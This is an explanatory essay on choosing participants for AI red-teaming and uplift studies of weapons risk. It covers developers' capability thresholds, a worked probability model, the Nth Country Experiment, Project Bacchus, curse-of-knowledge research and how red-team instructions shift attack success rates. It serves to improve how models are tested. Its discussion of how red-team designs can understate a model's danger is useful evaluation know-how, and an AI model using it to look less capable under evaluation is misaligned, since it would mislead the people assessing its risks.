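# Whether expert red teams can stand in for attackers who lack expertise across domains

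## Why the choice of participants changes the measured danger

Red teaming means assigning people to play an attacker to assess a danger or a defence. The name comes from military exercises, and computer security firms later borrowed it for break-ins staged at a client's request. AI developers now use red teams to find out what harm a person could do with their models. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) traces the company's use of outside red teamers back to 2022 and quotes the definition in a 2023 US executive order: "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Much of this work concerns bias, privacy or offensive images. Testing for mass harm is narrower, because the developer wants to know whether a model could help someone carry out an attack, such as the release of a pathogen,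 that the person could not otherwise have managed.

The usual measure is uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than similar people do without it. To measure it, researchers compare a group that has the model with a control group that does the same task under the same conditions without it, usually with internet search only. If 50 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the control group finish the task, the uplift is ten percentage points. The two groups have to match, because a biologist with a model will usually beat a layperson without one even if the model doesn't help. When the groups match, the result holds for people like them but may not hold for anyone else.

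A red team with too much expertise can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose an attack requires knowing biology, breaking into computers and moving money undetected. A developer gives a model to a leading virologist, a professional hacker and a specialist in financial crime, and finds that they plan the attack hardly any better than a similar team without it. The model may be harmless, or the team may already have had the expertise it could provide. The attackers the developer fears know only one of the three fields, or none, so the model might help them more.

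Developers still have decent reasons to recruit specialists. Someone has to judge whether the model's answers are right, and Ahmad and colleagues expect this to get harder, since judging the outputs of better models will require more knowledge. Specialists also know what to ask, which helps with elicitation, or getting a model's best performance out of it. Finally, testing a model with its refusals removed may give the tester dangerous knowledge, which is less of a worry if the tester already has it. But the need for expert judgement is only a reason to have experts grade the answers, not to have them play the attacker as well, and a study can assign the two jobs to different people.

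### The attackers in the developers' thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy with capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the policy calls for further assessment or stronger safeguards. Most of the thresholds for biological and chemical weapons specify who is receiving the help. This description of the attacker partly determines whom the company should recruit for a test.

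Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which differ partly in whom the model helps. A model reaches CB-1 if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then deploy, known weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. Anthropic's example of a basic background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. CB-2 concerns help for "threat actors (for example, moderately resourced expert-backed teams)" with novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 did.

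That wording dates from April 2026, and Anthropic was already unhappy with the second half, CB-2. Read literally, CB-2 would cover any model that made a weapons team generally more productive, as many models do. Anthropic meant a much larger gain, comparable to continuous access to a world-leading expert. Version 3.3 of its policy, effective 26 May, revised the novel-weapons threshold "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). The policy's description of the more capable attacker had also changed before. One earlier version described a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists approaching the level of a state-backed weapons laboratory, and version 2.1, of March 2025, added a threshold about moderately resourced state programmes. Someone recruiting participants to match these descriptions would look for quite different people each time.

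OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to "'novice' actors (anyone with a basic relevant technical background)", enough for them to create known threats. The baseline is what the same people could do with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. (Anthropic's equivalent baseline is the tools of 2023.) A model is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or if it can complete the whole production cycle without a human once connected to laboratory equipment. OpenAI's "novice" has some relevant training, but from here on the word is used in a stricter sense, for someone with no training in any of the fields the attack requires.

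OpenAI defines its risk levels for cyberattacks by what the model can do, without specifying who is using it. High means, among other things, automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Critical means finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or devising and carrying out novel attacks on such targets given only a stated goal.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, restates these levels as tiers and adds a lower one. In biology, tier 1 covers minor help to experts, tier 2 covers meaningful help to people with a basic technical background, and tier 3 covers help that lets an expert create something new and highly dangerous. An expert panel that reports saving a little time has therefore produced a tier 1 finding but no finding on tier 2, because the panel included no people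 with only a basic technical background. The cyber tiers also mention users, though vaguely, with tier 2 involving "substantial capability uplift to small organizations".

These definitions may change. OpenAI promised to update the Preparedness Framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026). It was still using the existing levels on 1 September, when it identified Astra in *Path to Astra* as its first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity.

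Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1, describes attackers by their resources rather than their knowledge. It has two levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, both cover models that could enable "low- to medium-resourced actors" to pose a material risk of such attacks. The critical level applies to severe harm. The tracked level, which Google DeepMind (2025) added to its announcement of the framework in an update of 17 April 2026, applies to significant harm that falls short of severe. A poorly funded attacker could be a virologist or a teenager, and a model would help the two in very different ways. That difference matters for the company's own risk estimates. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes estimating the extra harm that would follow if "a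 relevant threat actor" were uplifted in a given scenario, though it warns that such estimates are highly uncertain. These estimates require uplift measured on people similar to that actor.

The definitions grade attackers by level (a basic background, an expert, a modest budget) but hardly at all by how many fields they are trained in. A single-domain attacker, trained in one needed field but not the others, therefore fits none of the thresholds cleanly. For example, a gifted computer intruder with no laboratory experience is an expert in cybersecurity. Under one reading of OpenAI's biology threshold, the same person is a technically trained "novice". Under another, their training isn't relevant and the threshold doesn't cover them.

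### A worked example with three steps

The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate how much the choice of participants matters. Suppose an attack has three steps, one each from biology, computer intrusion and finance, and succeeds only if every step does. Someone trained in a field completes its step with probability 0.8, and someone untrained does so with probability 0.1. If each figure is the chance of completing a step once the earlier steps have succeeded, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of the three steps' probabilities.

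Without AI, a panel that covers all three fields succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. A single-domain attacker succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.008, and a novice with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001.

Now suppose a model's help is a substitute, meaning that it replaces knowledge the user lacks. It lifts every weak step to 0.5 but teaches a specialist nothing, so strong steps stay at 0.8. The panel remains at 0.512, while the single-domain attacker rises to 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2 and the novice to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. The single-domain attacker has the larger absolute gain, 0.192 against 0.124, because their one strong step multiplies the two improved ones. The novice has the larger relative gain, reaching 125 times the starting chance against 25 times for the single-domain attacker.

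Neither measure shows any uplift for the panel, and neither would even if the model were far better. If the model raised the chance of success at every weak step to 0.8, any member of the public would have the same 0.512 chance of succeeding overall as three leading specialists. That would be a catastrophe for public safety, but the uplift measured on the panel would still be zero.

AI help can also complement skill, working better the more the user knows. For example, suppose it raises a step's probability of success, *p*, by 0.5*p*(1 − *p*). The factor *p* makes the help depend on existing skill, and the factor (1 − *p*) shrinks it as success approaches certainty. A specialist's step goes from 0.8 to 0.88, and an untrained person's from 0.1 to 0.145. The panel then rises from 0.512 to 0.681, the single-domain attacker from 0.008 to about 0.019, and the novice from 0.001 to 0.003. Here the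 panel shows the most uplift in absolute terms, about sixteen times as much as the single-domain attacker. The novice's chance still grows by the largest ratio, roughly tripling, but it starts at only one in a thousand.

| Who attacks | Without AI | With a substitute | Gain | With a complement | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel covering all three fields | 0.512 | 0.512 | 0 | 0.681 | 0.169 |
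| Stripped team covering two fields | 0.064 | 0.320 | 0.256 | 0.112 | 0.048 |
| Single-domain attacker | 0.008 | 0.200 | 0.192 | 0.019 | 0.011 |
| Novice | 0.001 | 0.125 | 0.124 | 0.003 | 0.002 |

The second row is for a stripped team, from which the organisers have deliberately left out one kind of expertise. A substitute for that expertise helps this team more than anyone else in the table, because the team has only one gap and is strong everywhere else. So if the developer removes one of the three specialists and changes nothing else, the measured uplift rises from the lowest in the column to the highest.

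The scoring method also changes the measured gain. Studies can seldom count completed attacks, and a trial with a few dozen people could not reliably detect success rates near one in a thousand, so researchers tend to score parts of a plan. If the score averages the three steps instead of multiplying them, the substitute raises the novice from 0.10 to 0.50, the single-domain attacker from 0.33 to 0.60, and the stripped team from 0.57 to 0.70. The novice now gains most and the stripped team least of the three, the reverse of the order in the table, although the model and the people are the same. The fully covered panel stays at 0.80 and shows no gain under either scoring method.

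Whether real models substitute for a user's expertise or complement it is an empirical question, and a single model can do both. Anthropic reported signs of each for Mythos Preview. Several of its expert evaluators independently concluded that the model "helps most where the user knows least", which suggests substitution. In the same document, the company also calls the model "a powerful force-multiplier of existing capabilities", which suggests complementarity. Neither remark is strong evidence. One evaluator cautioned that the model may only seem most helpful outside one's own field because one fails to notice its mistakes there, in which case some of the apparent substitution isn't real. The model could also substitute for expertise in the literature-heavy parts of an attack and complement it in the parts that call for judgement.

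### Limits on success and limits on uplift

Even when the panel's uplift is zero, its result is useful because its chance of success with AI is an upper limit on everyone else's. In the example, the panel's chance is 0.512 with the substitute, against 0.320, 0.200 and 0.125 for the others, and 0.681 with the complement, against much smaller numbers. The limit rests on a fairly mild assumption. If *f*(*p*) is the chance of completing a step with the model when the chance without it is *p*, the assumption is that *f* never falls as *p* rises, so knowing more never leaves a person worse off once they have the model. The panel starts with the highest *p* at every step, so it also has the highest *f*(*p*) at every step, and the product over its three steps is at least as high as anyone else's.

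Uplift is the difference between two products, success with the model minus success without it. The panel has the largest value of both, so its uplift can be larger or smaller than that of weaker attackers. The panel's success is therefore an upper limit on theirs, but the same isn't true of uplift.

The lower the cap, the more useful it is. If the best specialists in every relevant field can't produce a workable plan with the model and ample time, then attackers who know less and have no more time or money probably can't either. But if specialists already succeed about half the time without the model, the cap is at least 0.512, which rules out very little. Anthropic faced a version of this problem. Because experts can reach credible plans for catastrophe without the model, the company based its reading of the panel mainly on the experts' ratings of how much the model helped. Unlike the experts'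 performance with the model, those ratings don't limit what other attackers could achieve.

The assumption behind the cap can also fail. Specialists sometimes overrule correct advice that a beginner would have followed, or barely consult a model because they think they know the answer. An outsider with six months may get more out of the same model than a professor with two days. If the model completes a step by itself, *f* is flat for that step because everyone has the same chance of success, regardless of training. OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity describes roughly this situation, which may be why it doesn't need to describe the attacker.

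### Pooled panels and separate raters

"Expert panel" can mean two arrangements, and the concern applies differently to each. In a pooled panel (the top row of the table), specialists from several fields work as one team and fill gaps in each other's knowledge. In a separate panel, each specialist works with the model alone and gives a verdict, and the developer then takes a median or counts the high scores. Anthropic's 2026 panel was separate, with more than a dozen experts each rating the model's uplift from 0 to 4.

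Specialists working separately each have gaps in their expertise, so they can in principle reveal a danger that a pooled panel can't, depending on what each is asked to do. A virologist who uses the model to plan the entire three-step attack is a single-domain participant and, with the substitute, gains 0.192. If the same virologist is asked only about the virology, that step stays at 0.8. If three specialists are each asked only about their own field, the developer records three gains of zero and a median of zero, even though each specialist would have gained a lot from the model on the whole task.

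Experts can avoid this problem by grading the advice against an outside standard, such as the help a junior specialist could give, rather than by how much it helped them. They can then give high marks to advice that told them nothing new. However, the grade is only a forecast of how much the advice would help someone less knowledgeable, because no such person tries to use it during the exercise.

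The panels that developers describe do not span biology, intrusion and finance. Anthropic lists virologists, immunologists, synthetic biologists and biosecurity researchers, and separately two specialists in chemical weapons. Ahmad and colleagues organise OpenAI's testing by area, including natural sciences, cybersecurity and weapons risks, with separate questions for each. They mention finance only in passing, as something a model with access to tools might do. The closest they come to a combined attack is the heading for dangerous planning, which covers attack planning, acquiring illegal materials and getting around safeguards. Neither account describes specialists from all three fields working as one team. Somebody may have run such a team, since companies publish only part of their testing, and RAND, an American policy research institute, has at least varied the mix of expertise across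 its attack-planning cells. But on this evidence, a panel with expertise in every relevant field is a theoretical extreme. Anthropic's panel comes closest to it within biology, where the specialists have few gaps. Their tasks were also biological, from designing an agent to disseminating it, so the exercise gave the model little chance to supply what they did not know about breaking into a network or moving money.

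## The Nth Country Experiment: physicists with no weapons knowledge, 1964 to 1967

The idea of matching the red team to the attacker predates AI, and a well-documented early case concerns nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s American officials worried about the "Nth country", the next state to get the bomb. France had become the fourth nuclear power in 1960, and in 1963 President Kennedy warned of a world with 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, wanted to know how hard it would be for a newcomer to design a bomb. People find it hard to set aside what they know, so instead of asking its own bomb designers, some of the best in the world, to play beginners, the laboratory gave the problem to physicists who had never worked on weapons.

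The experiment tested whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" and limited to unclassified technology could produce a credible design (Frank, *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment*, 1967). David Dobson, an atomic physicist from Berkeley, and David Pipkorn, a solid-state physicist from Illinois, began work part-time in May 1964 on one-year appointments. Robert Selden, an Army research associate who had written his thesis on liquid helium, joined full-time in March 1965. Pipkorn left after the first year and a half, and Dobson and Selden completed the work. All three had received their doctorates in 1964.

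Before learning how their design had done, Dobson and Selden recorded what they had known at the start. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics, though he had picked some up for his thesis. Selden had taken one semester of it, from a Los Alamos veteran who spent part of an hour reminiscing, and had received three hours of Army instruction on the effects of nuclear weapons. As far as Selden could remember, he had never heard of implosion, the method the team ended up using. Both men were generalists rather than novices, in that they were trained scientists whose speciality was not the one the task called for.

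### Rules to keep the recruits uninformed

The recruits could use any unclassified source they could find, provided they recorded it. US law treats a weapon design as secret whoever produces it, so Livermore had to give them security clearances and an office inside its fence, but it forbade them to look at anything classified. One staff member, A. J. Hudgins, was their only personal contact for the experiment. They submitted everything technical in writing to a committee of laboratory staff. In *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969), Frank explains that this arrangement was meant to prevent leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions".

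When the team wanted a calculation or an experiment, they had to specify the problem themselves. Livermore's support groups then worked out an answer using only techniques from the open literature, and the committee sent it back on paper. The team received the results of calculations but not the computer codes. According to *How two students built an A-bomb* (Burkeman, 2003), the team never knew whether a test result came from a real test or a hypothetical one.

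The committee answered only what the team asked. Frank compared it to a New Englander who, when a tourist asks whether this road goes to Boston, says yes without mentioning that the tourist is driving the wrong way.

The laboratory also played the rest of the imaginary state. A "Treasury Department" told the team the country could afford to produce only one of the two main bomb materials. The rules assumed workshops could make any material into any shape. The experiment did not cover obtaining the nuclear material, which Selden later called "really the major problem".

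### Three phases and three man-years

The designers described three phases of work, which they recognized only when writing up the project. In the first, they learned the basic concepts, reaching about the level of a 1960 study by the National Planning Association, an American policy group. In the second, they turned those concepts into a first complete design, which they had by December 1965. In the third, they spent 1966 on more demanding calculations, which they had expected to take a month or two, and submitted a final design that they considered credible without a test explosion. They wrote that they would have submitted the earlier design if they had known how long the third phase would take.

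They also chose to design an implosion bomb, the type dropped on Nagasaki, rather than the simpler gun type dropped on Hiroshima, partly because it was a more "challenging, and hence appealing problem". They thought they could have finished a gun design much sooner. F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, the Livermore physicists who reviewed the work, objected that the government of a real Nth country might care more about quick results than an interesting problem.

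The experiment took about three man-years. The designers estimated that the main report accounted for half a man-year of that, but Frank later said that nearly half the total went to the final report and other documentation. By Frank's figure, the design itself took rather less work than the usual summary of the experiment suggests.

### Whether the design would have worked

On 10 April 1967 the laboratory tested the design hypothetically. The committee held a small party, with a cake that read "Welcome to the Club", to celebrate "N = 6" (China had become the fifth nuclear power in 1964).

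The standard for success was a "militarily significant yield". The team was told only that a few such weapons should give a small nation a significant effect on its foreign relations. Eby and Germain checked the design against Livermore's own calculations, using codes the team had never had. Their verdict is unclear because, as Burr (2003) explains in *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns*, the Energy Department released the summary report in 1995 without its specific conclusions on whether the design was practicable.

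Popular accounts were less cautious. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* summarised Stober's (2003) article, *No Experience Necessary*, as showing that three postdocs "with no nuclear knowledge could design a working atom bomb". The claim that they had no nuclear knowledge is wrong, since Selden had a semester of nuclear physics. The historian Alex Wellerstein disputed the claim that they could design a working bomb. In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, Wellerstein (2012) pointed out that nothing legible in the summary report shows that anyone except the designers believed the bomb would work as expected. The surviving fragments of Eby and Germain's critique are mostly unfavourable. Livermore's calculations differed from two of the team's numbers, and the reviewers thought that "confidence in the expected yield is unwarranted".

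Wellerstein had one piece of contrary evidence. In 2003, Dobson told Burkeman that after the two men's last briefing at Livermore, Frank had told them the device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Wellerstein found this too vague to settle much and guessed that the yield would have been a few kilotons at most. There is also some reason to be careful with these memories. Selden told Burkeman that Edward Teller, the physicist behind the hydrogen bomb, had interviewed him for the job, but in the 1967 record he names a different interviewer, Glenn Werth, though there may have been two interviews. In 2019, the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* still described the outcome as undetermined.

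The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that gets government records declassified, has since published documents that make it more likely the experiment succeeded. In his 1968 briefing to officials, Frank said outright that it had succeeded and that this fact was not classified. A State Department notice described the result as "a workable nuclear weapons design". These sources aren't independent, because the official who wrote the notice had already heard the laboratory's briefing, and the remark about the bang was also Frank's. But Frank was a veteran weapons designer with access to the calculations, and he was speaking to people with clearances, some of them at rival laboratories. Eby and Germain's criticism is also compatible with his account, because a bomb can miss its designers' predicted yield and still destroy a city. Livermore probably thought the design would produce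 a significant explosion, though how large is still secret.

### The case for recruiting people who don't know

The strength of Livermore's method is that nobody had to pretend to be a beginner. The recruits' ignorance affected their work in ways an expert would have struggled to invent. Early on, they were so conscious of how little they knew that they put off some requests, and dropped others, to avoid looking foolish in front of senior staff. In late 1965 they thought certain further calculations essential but did not realise that these would change their whole understanding of the problem, whereas a weapons designer would already have known which approach to take.

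The three physicists were very able, however. When someone at a briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested they could not. Livermore selected its physicists strictly and its postdoctoral researchers even more strictly, and he placed the three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about weaker teams and none about people without scientific training.

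The experiment also removed only one kind of expertise. The physicists didn't know how to design a bomb, but the committee could call on Livermore's senior staff and computers for whatever supporting work the team could specify. Livermore also assumed that engineering and manufacture would go perfectly. In the earlier three-step example, this amounts to leaving one step to the recruits and treating the others as certain to succeed. That is a reasonable way to study one gap in knowledge, but an attacker with several gaps would have had a much harder time. Wellerstein's doubts were partly about this. He suspected that three physics postdocs did not combine enough of the necessary skills, and thought that more experienced physicists with some engineering and chemistry might have done better.

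Some knowledge may also have leaked to the recruits, who worked inside a weapons laboratory for three years and carefully listed the hints they noticed. Once, a secretary rushed to collect seminar notices that had been sent out before they were declassified, and the team inferred that the material mattered to the laboratory. Another time, a colleague who assumed that Dobson was joining the weapons programme began telling him what was surprising about thermonuclear weapons, and Dobson cut him off. Dobson didn't consider this a serious leak, because published books made the same point. But he and Selden could list only the hints they recognised. The committee's written replies could have steered them too, if only by showing which lines of work were worth pursuing, although a real state would also learn from its own failed tests.

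Other features of the experiment made the task harder than it would be for a real state. Frank thought the written-only rule deprived the designers of a "vital feedback process", the chance to explain and defend their ideas to colleagues with different expertise. The designers complained of the time they spent wording requests and interpreting the answers. They also worked part-time for much of the project and, as Eby and Germain noted, on the harder kind of bomb. We can't tell whether these difficulties outweighed the help they got, so three man-years is a poor estimate of how long anyone else would need.

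The most serious limitation is that Livermore ran only one team, with no second group of recruits and no experienced designers doing the same task under the same rules. One success is enough to show that people like these could produce a design, which was most of what the laboratory wanted to know, but not how often they would succeed or what made the difference. The library was clearly important. The designers listed the literature published since 1945 among their advantages over wartime Los Alamos, along with knowing that a bomb could be built. But measuring how much the library helped would have required a similar team without it. A failure would have been even harder to interpret, since it could have come from missing knowledge, the awkward rules, or these particular three people.

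Recruits like these can also be used in only one experiment. By 1967 Dobson and Selden knew a great deal about bombs, and in their report they had to be careful to describe the basic concepts as they had understood them early on. Frank still asked briefing audiences not to reveal anything classified in their questions, to keep the two men "unclassified". The laboratory stopped keeping classified information from them in September 1968, and Selden went to work in one of its weapons design groups. A developer testing every new AI model this way would need new people each time. Later biology trials have nonetheless used the approach, including the pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), whose participants had no biology-lab experience.

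### Project Bacchus

The US Defense Department ran a similar experiment with biological weapons around 1999 and 2000, usually known as Project Bacchus (from the acronym BACUS). Its Defense Threat Reduction Agency had a small production plant built at the Nevada Test Site from commercially available equipment, for about $1.6 million. The plant made harmless bacteria as a stand-in for anthrax, so unlike the Livermore physicists, the team had to make something as well as design it. The main purpose was to find out whether such a plant would give off signs that intelligence agencies could detect.

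The project is often cited for what it implies about the skill an attacker needs. The Bipartisan WMD Terrorism Research Center's *Bio-Response Report Card* (2011) states that people with no background in making bioweapons, and no access to classified information from the old American programme, produced a significant quantity of high-quality material. That description could fit a layperson or a professor of microbiology, so the project may be less like the Nth Country Experiment than it sounds. The Center itself described the danger as a small team "with graduate training in several key disciplines", which is far more expertise than amateurs have.

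Its source for the project was a 2001 book by the journalists Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad. In *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001), the *New York Times* article that disclosed the project that September, they wrote that "Pentagon experts" had assembled the plant. Both descriptions could be true if the builders were experts in something other than bioweapons. The agency's spokeswoman, Major Linda Ritchie, didn't clear this up. In AlterNet's *A Visit to a Government Germ Factory* (2001), she said the work would take some knowledge of "maybe microbiology, electricity" and running a production system, and that someone like her, with no technical background, would find it difficult. She could not say how many people had worked there. Livermore recorded its recruits' degrees, thesis topics and even which laboratory open days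 they had attended. Without at least the Nevada team's degrees, Bacchus is weak evidence about what an untrained group could do.

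## Asking experts to act as if they knew less

Recruiting people who lack the relevant knowledge, as Livermore did, is slow, and each recruit can take part only once. A developer that already has a panel of specialists might prefer to use them as stand-ins for weaker attackers. It could tell them to behave like beginners, or restrict what they may use and for how long. It could also let them do their best and argue that no weaker attacker would do better. Each approach can be useful, but none reliably measures how much a model would help a beginner.

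### Guessing what a beginner knows

An expert playing a beginner has to work out what a beginner would think. Economists had generally assumed that better-informed people can do this by ignoring knowledge the other person lacks. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989) tested this assumption in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* and found that people consistently fail to ignore such knowledge.

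They first gave 51 students at the Wharton business school reports on eight real companies, with earnings up to 1979, and asked them to predict each company's earnings per share for 1980. Two months later, they gave other students the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings filled in, and asked them to estimate the first group's average prediction. These students should have ignored the 1980 figure, which the first group hadn't seen, but their estimates shifted towards it.

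The researchers expressed the bias as a weight, *w*:

estimate = *w* × (what the informed person knows) + (1 − *w*) × (what the uninformed group believed)

Someone who ignores the extra information completely has a *w* of 0, and someone who assumes everybody shares it has a *w* of 1. For example, if the first group predicted $3.00 on average and the company earned $4.00, an estimate of $3.40 gives a *w* of 0.4.

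One of the companies, Diamond Shamrock, shows how this could happen. It earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. The report included a remark that an acquisition had cut the 1979 figure by about 30 cents and would matter less the next year. Anyone who knows the 1980 figure can see that this remark explains the rise, and may suppose that other readers picked it out too, though to a reader without the figure it is one remark among many. Camerer and colleagues offered this only as an illustration, but a virologist reading a model's answer could be in a similar position. The one sentence that matters is obvious to the virologist, who may not realise that a beginner would overlook it.

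Payment and practice didn't remove the bias. The researchers paid 19 business students at the University of Chicago a dollar for each accurate estimate. They offered another 13 the same payment and told them the right answer after each guess, but this group was just as biased. Trading did reduce the bias. Two groups of nine Wharton students bought and sold an asset that paid out the first group's average prediction, and their estimates were about half as biased as those of the Chicago students, who worked alone. The difference was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies. Trading seems to have helped partly because the less biased traders had some idea that they were, and traded slightly more often. An expert panel could imitate this by giving more say to the members who are best at judging beginners, but it would first have to test some beginners to find out who those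 members are.

A smaller check in the same study supports Livermore's approach. The researchers asked 31 Chicago students to guess the first group's average prediction. These students had not seen the 1980 earnings either, so they had no knowledge to set aside, and their guesses showed no consistent bias.

Pamela Hinds studied how long a beginner needs for a practical task, which is closer to red teaming. In her 1999 experiment, described in OpenSesame's *Want To Share Your Expertise?*, participants estimated how long someone who had never used a mobile phone would take to learn tasks such as saving a voicemail. Experts guessed too low, and those with more expertise were further off. Hinds tried asking them to recall their own learning, and then tried giving them a list of problems that beginners commonly run into, but neither helped. The experts broke the task into as many steps as beginners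 did, but they misjudged how hard each step would be. An expert playing a novice attacker might make the same mistake and go through a realistic series of steps much too quickly.

*The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge* (Tullis and Feder, 2022) found evidence that learning an answer deprives people of a useful cue to how hard the question is for others. That would be harder for experts to correct than a habit of relying too heavily on their own experience. In the first experiment, 131 students answered 40 trivia questions. After each one, they saw the correct answer and estimated what percentage of other students would know it without studying. They then went through all the questions twice more. A separate group of 100 students had already supplied the true percentages. As the participants learned the answers, their estimates became less accurate overall, and they became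 worse at telling easy questions from hard ones, though both effects were modest. In the first round, struggling with a question was a useful sign that other people would struggle too, but participants lost that sign once they had learned the answer.

In another of their experiments, Tullis and Feder got people to rely less on their own knowledge, but the estimates didn't improve. If they are right, telling experts to set their knowledge aside won't help much, because the experts have nothing better to use in its place. Other researchers had already tried explicit warnings, instructions to take the other person's perspective, and rewards and punishments, all without success.

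People misremember their own ignorance, which makes it harder for experts to play beginners by recalling when they were beginners themselves. *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief* describes an experiment by Fischhoff and Beyth (1975) in which participants estimated, before President Nixon's visit to the Soviet Union, the likelihood of various outcomes, such as an agreement on a joint space programme. After learning what had happened, they tried to recall their estimates, and their memories shifted towards the actual outcomes. Other hindsight experiments give people the answer first and ask how they would have responded without it, which is almost exactly what an expert has to do when playing a beginner. Professional training doesn't seem to protect against hindsight bias. Camerer and colleagues cite research showing that after public discussions of medical cases, doctors think the diseases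 were easier to diagnose than they really were.

Experts who only act as judges may have a related problem. Larson and Billeter (2017), in *Adaptation and Fallibility in Experts' Judgments of Novice Performers*, studied competition judges, whom organisers often choose for their skill as performers, and found evidence that expertise can make their judgements less accurate. Expertise could also make experts less accurate when they forecast how much a model's answer would help a beginner.

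### Behaving like a beginner

The experiments so far test prediction. A red-teamer playing a beginner also has to behave like one, by not using what they know during the task. The traders in the earnings experiment came a little closer to this, since they had to act on their estimates, but they still had to predict what other people had said.

Camerer and colleagues cite one experiment that did look at behaviour, by Forsythe, Kennan and Sopher (1987). Two people bargained over a sum of money, and only one of them knew how large it was. To take full advantage of this, the informed bargainer should have made the same offer whatever the amount, so that the offer didn't reveal it. Instead, informed bargainers offered more when there was more to divide. They may have been unable to act as if they didn't know the amount, or they may just have wanted to be fair.

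None of these experiments had an expert spend days on a technical problem while pretending not to know the field. The case against role-play is therefore indirect, and parts of role-play may be easier than the psychology suggests. A chemist can decline to write down a formula they remember, but it is harder to hold back the knowledge they use to choose what to ask a model, decide which answers to believe and notice that a plan has gone wrong. An expert might ask a convincingly naive question, get an answer that contains a mistake, and then ask a follow-up that no beginner would have thought of.

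Imperfect role-play can distort uplift in either direction. Suppose an expert playing a beginner performs somewhere between a real beginner and a specialist, and let *w* now stand for how far along that range they are. If *w* is the same with and without the model, then:

measured uplift = *w* × (specialist's uplift) + (1 − *w*) × (beginner's uplift)

In the earlier worked example, a model that substitutes for expertise raised an untrained person's chance of completing one step from 0.1 to 0.5 and left a specialist's at 0.8. An expert who plays an untrained person but performs halfway between the two, with a *w* of 0.5, goes from 0.45 to 0.65. The measured uplift is 0.20, half the untrained person's real gain of 0.40. With the model that complements expertise, the specialist gained 0.08 and the untrained person 0.045, so the same expert gains about 0.063, which overstates the untrained person's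 gain. The developer can't correct for these errors without knowing *w* and whether the model substitutes for expertise or complements it, which is part of what the test was supposed to find out.

The value of *w* could also change when the expert has access to the model. An expert might match a beginner's 0.1 when working alone but be unable to resist correcting the model's mistakes. If those corrections bring the expert to 0.65 with the model, the measured uplift is 0.55, well above the beginner's 0.40.

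### How the wording of instructions changes results

What organisers tell a red team affects what it finds, even when nobody is pretending to know less. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 AI red-teaming exercises and methods (38 manual and 190 automated). The instructions differed in thirteen ways, including their length, how precisely they named the harm, and the expertise they called for, which ranged from none in particular to that of licensed professionals.

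The researchers then took five sets of instructions from real exercises and rewrote each to name three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. They had an AI model write 100 attacks under each version and tried them on five target models, for 22,500 attacks in all. Attacks succeeded 21.7 percent of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4 percent when they didn't. They succeeded 15.1 percent of the time when the instructions defined the harm and 18.7 percent when they didn't. Medium-length instructions had a lower success rate than short or long ones.

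The figures for examples and definitions are less reliable than they look. Rewriting the five original texts didn't change whether each one had examples, so some other difference between the texts could explain the gap. The researchers did deliberately vary the kind of harm. Changing it typically shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, close to the 1.31 for changing the target model. The general patterns also held when they repeated the study with a frontier model, first as the attacker and then as the target.

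Two developers could therefore test the same model with equally skilled attackers and report different levels of danger because they worded the task differently. But the attackers in this experiment were AI models, and the researchers held expertise fixed. They say that no one has tested how role-play affects what red-teamers can draw out of a model. So there is good reason to think that wording matters, but no evidence that telling an expert to "act like a beginner" makes them a useful substitute for one. Feffer and colleagues recommend that organisers publish their instructions, or at least describe them where the full text would be dangerous. Readers of a study that used role-play would especially need the instructions, since nothing else separates the supposed beginners from ordinary experts.

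### Limiting a team by rule

Computer security firms have long employed skilled people to imitate particular opponents, and they restrict what those people may do rather than relying on acting alone. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025), the US National Security Agency began using red teams to assess classified systems in the 1980s. In what security professionals now call adversary emulation, a team models its tactics on a specific group that might attack the client, often using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real intruders have used.

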